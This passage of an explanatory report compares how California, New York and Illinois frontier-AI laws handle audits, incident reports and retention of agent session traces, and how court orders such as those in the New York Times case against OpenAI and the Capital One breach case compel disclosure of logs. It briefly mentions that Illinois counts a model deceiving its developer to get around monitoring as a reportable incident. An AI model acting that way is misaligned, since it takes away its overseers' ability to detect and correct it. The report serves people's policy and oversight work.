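*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm client alert by Pozza, Scott and White, describes how reporting deadlines differ between California and New York. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the alert, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped a third-party audit that had been in earlier drafts. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

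The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The audit duty applies to developers of such models whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and public reports, and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. This is narrower than judging whether the models are safe, so a developer could follow a weak safety framework and still pass.

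Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that also sold monitoring software to the developer would be disqualified.

Under the Illinois Act, the auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying or removing documents. Illinois comes closest to settling where the evidence stays, but it leaves that choice to the developer.

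It is less clear whether the auditor can insist on seeing traces. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious flag raised by its monitoring software. The developer might offer a table of flags and review dates as sufficient evidence, while the auditor might want to read some of the sessions to judge the quality of the reviews. The audit provisions don't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. The auditor has some leverage, though. Its report must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so the auditor could state there that it saw only totals.

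A ban on copying also makes the audit harder to check later. US auditors of listed companies have to keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that inspectors can review their work. In Illinois, the developer publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends it to the state. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and any passage it redacts from a published document for five years. The audit provisions set no period for the traces or notes behind the report, so these could be discarded long before the report is.

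Incident reports contain even less of the underlying evidence. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short statement of what happened. An event can qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a qualifying event has occurred. Someone would probably have to read the traces to establish this, so a developer that keeps few logs might never have anything to report. From 2029, the state will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

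None of the three laws gives outsiders a general right to traces or requires developers to store them in a particular place. Pozza and colleagues report that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, so the state may add detail.

### Orders to preserve and disclose

Courts can order companies to hand over records that no regulator has asked for. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents in the other's "possession, custody or control". Control often includes the right to get a document back from someone else, so the payments company would probably have to retrieve traces that its vendor stores. Either side can also subpoena a vendor or auditor that isn't part of the case. A company that expects to be sued must stop routinely deleting relevant records, though it needn't have kept everything before that.

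Such orders can be broad. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the news organisations suing believed that users' conversations contained evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted and data from API customers that OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. A user tried to intervene to object, but the judge refused.

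The order did not affect API customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. If the payments company had been using OpenAI's models to grade its sessions in the summer of 2025 without such a contract, OpenAI would have had to keep the excerpts past the normal deadline because of a dispute in which the company had no part. This would have been true even if the company hosted its own monitoring server, and the excerpts might have included the refund customer's details.

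The duty to keep new data ended in late September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search those conversations itself and hand over only those related to the organisations' work. That proposal resembled an arrangement in which the client runs the search and the outsider sees only the results. A district judge upheld Judge Wang's order in January 2026.

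Every outside organisation that holds a copy of a trace is another that can be subpoenaed for it. The vendor may have less reason than the client to resist, and unless its contract requires it to warn the client, the client might not find out in time to object. Storing the copy abroad doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid warrant can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in London. If a client's "on-premises" store is in a private cloud, the cloud company may therefore be another holder to consider.

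Keeping everything in-house leaves fewer organisations that could receive a court order, but the client can still receive one. Capital One, an American bank, did so after a 2019 breach that exposed data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Its lawyers had the security company Mandiant investigate and write a report. When customers sued, Capital One argued unsuccessfully that it could withhold the report because Mandiant had prepared it for litigation.

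In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach, and a district judge agreed the following month. Although Capital One had hired Mandiant through lawyers, the report still had a business purpose. Capital One had already been paying Mandiant for such work before the breach, under very similar terms, and would probably have commissioned a similar report without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

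An evaluation of AI agents is at least as exposed to compelled disclosure, because companies usually commission one to improve their systems or reassure a customer. A finding that a fifth of a company's laptops had no monitoring would be useful evidence for anyone suing over a leaked password. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about embedded assessors uncovering misconduct that creates legal risks, and suggest agreeing beforehand on how to handle compelled disclosure. The agreement can require the assessor to notify the developer and let it object, but it can't override a court order.

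A company can sometimes keep an investigation confidential by running it separately for its lawyers. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one inquiry for ordinary business purposes and another to help its lawyers prepare for lawsuits, and a court let it withhold most of the disputed documents from the second. A lawyer's request for an analysis doesn't make the underlying facts and logs secret. The payments company could organise a review of its leaked passwords in the same way, but using that review to win better terms from its insurer would make it harder to argue that the purpose was legal advice.
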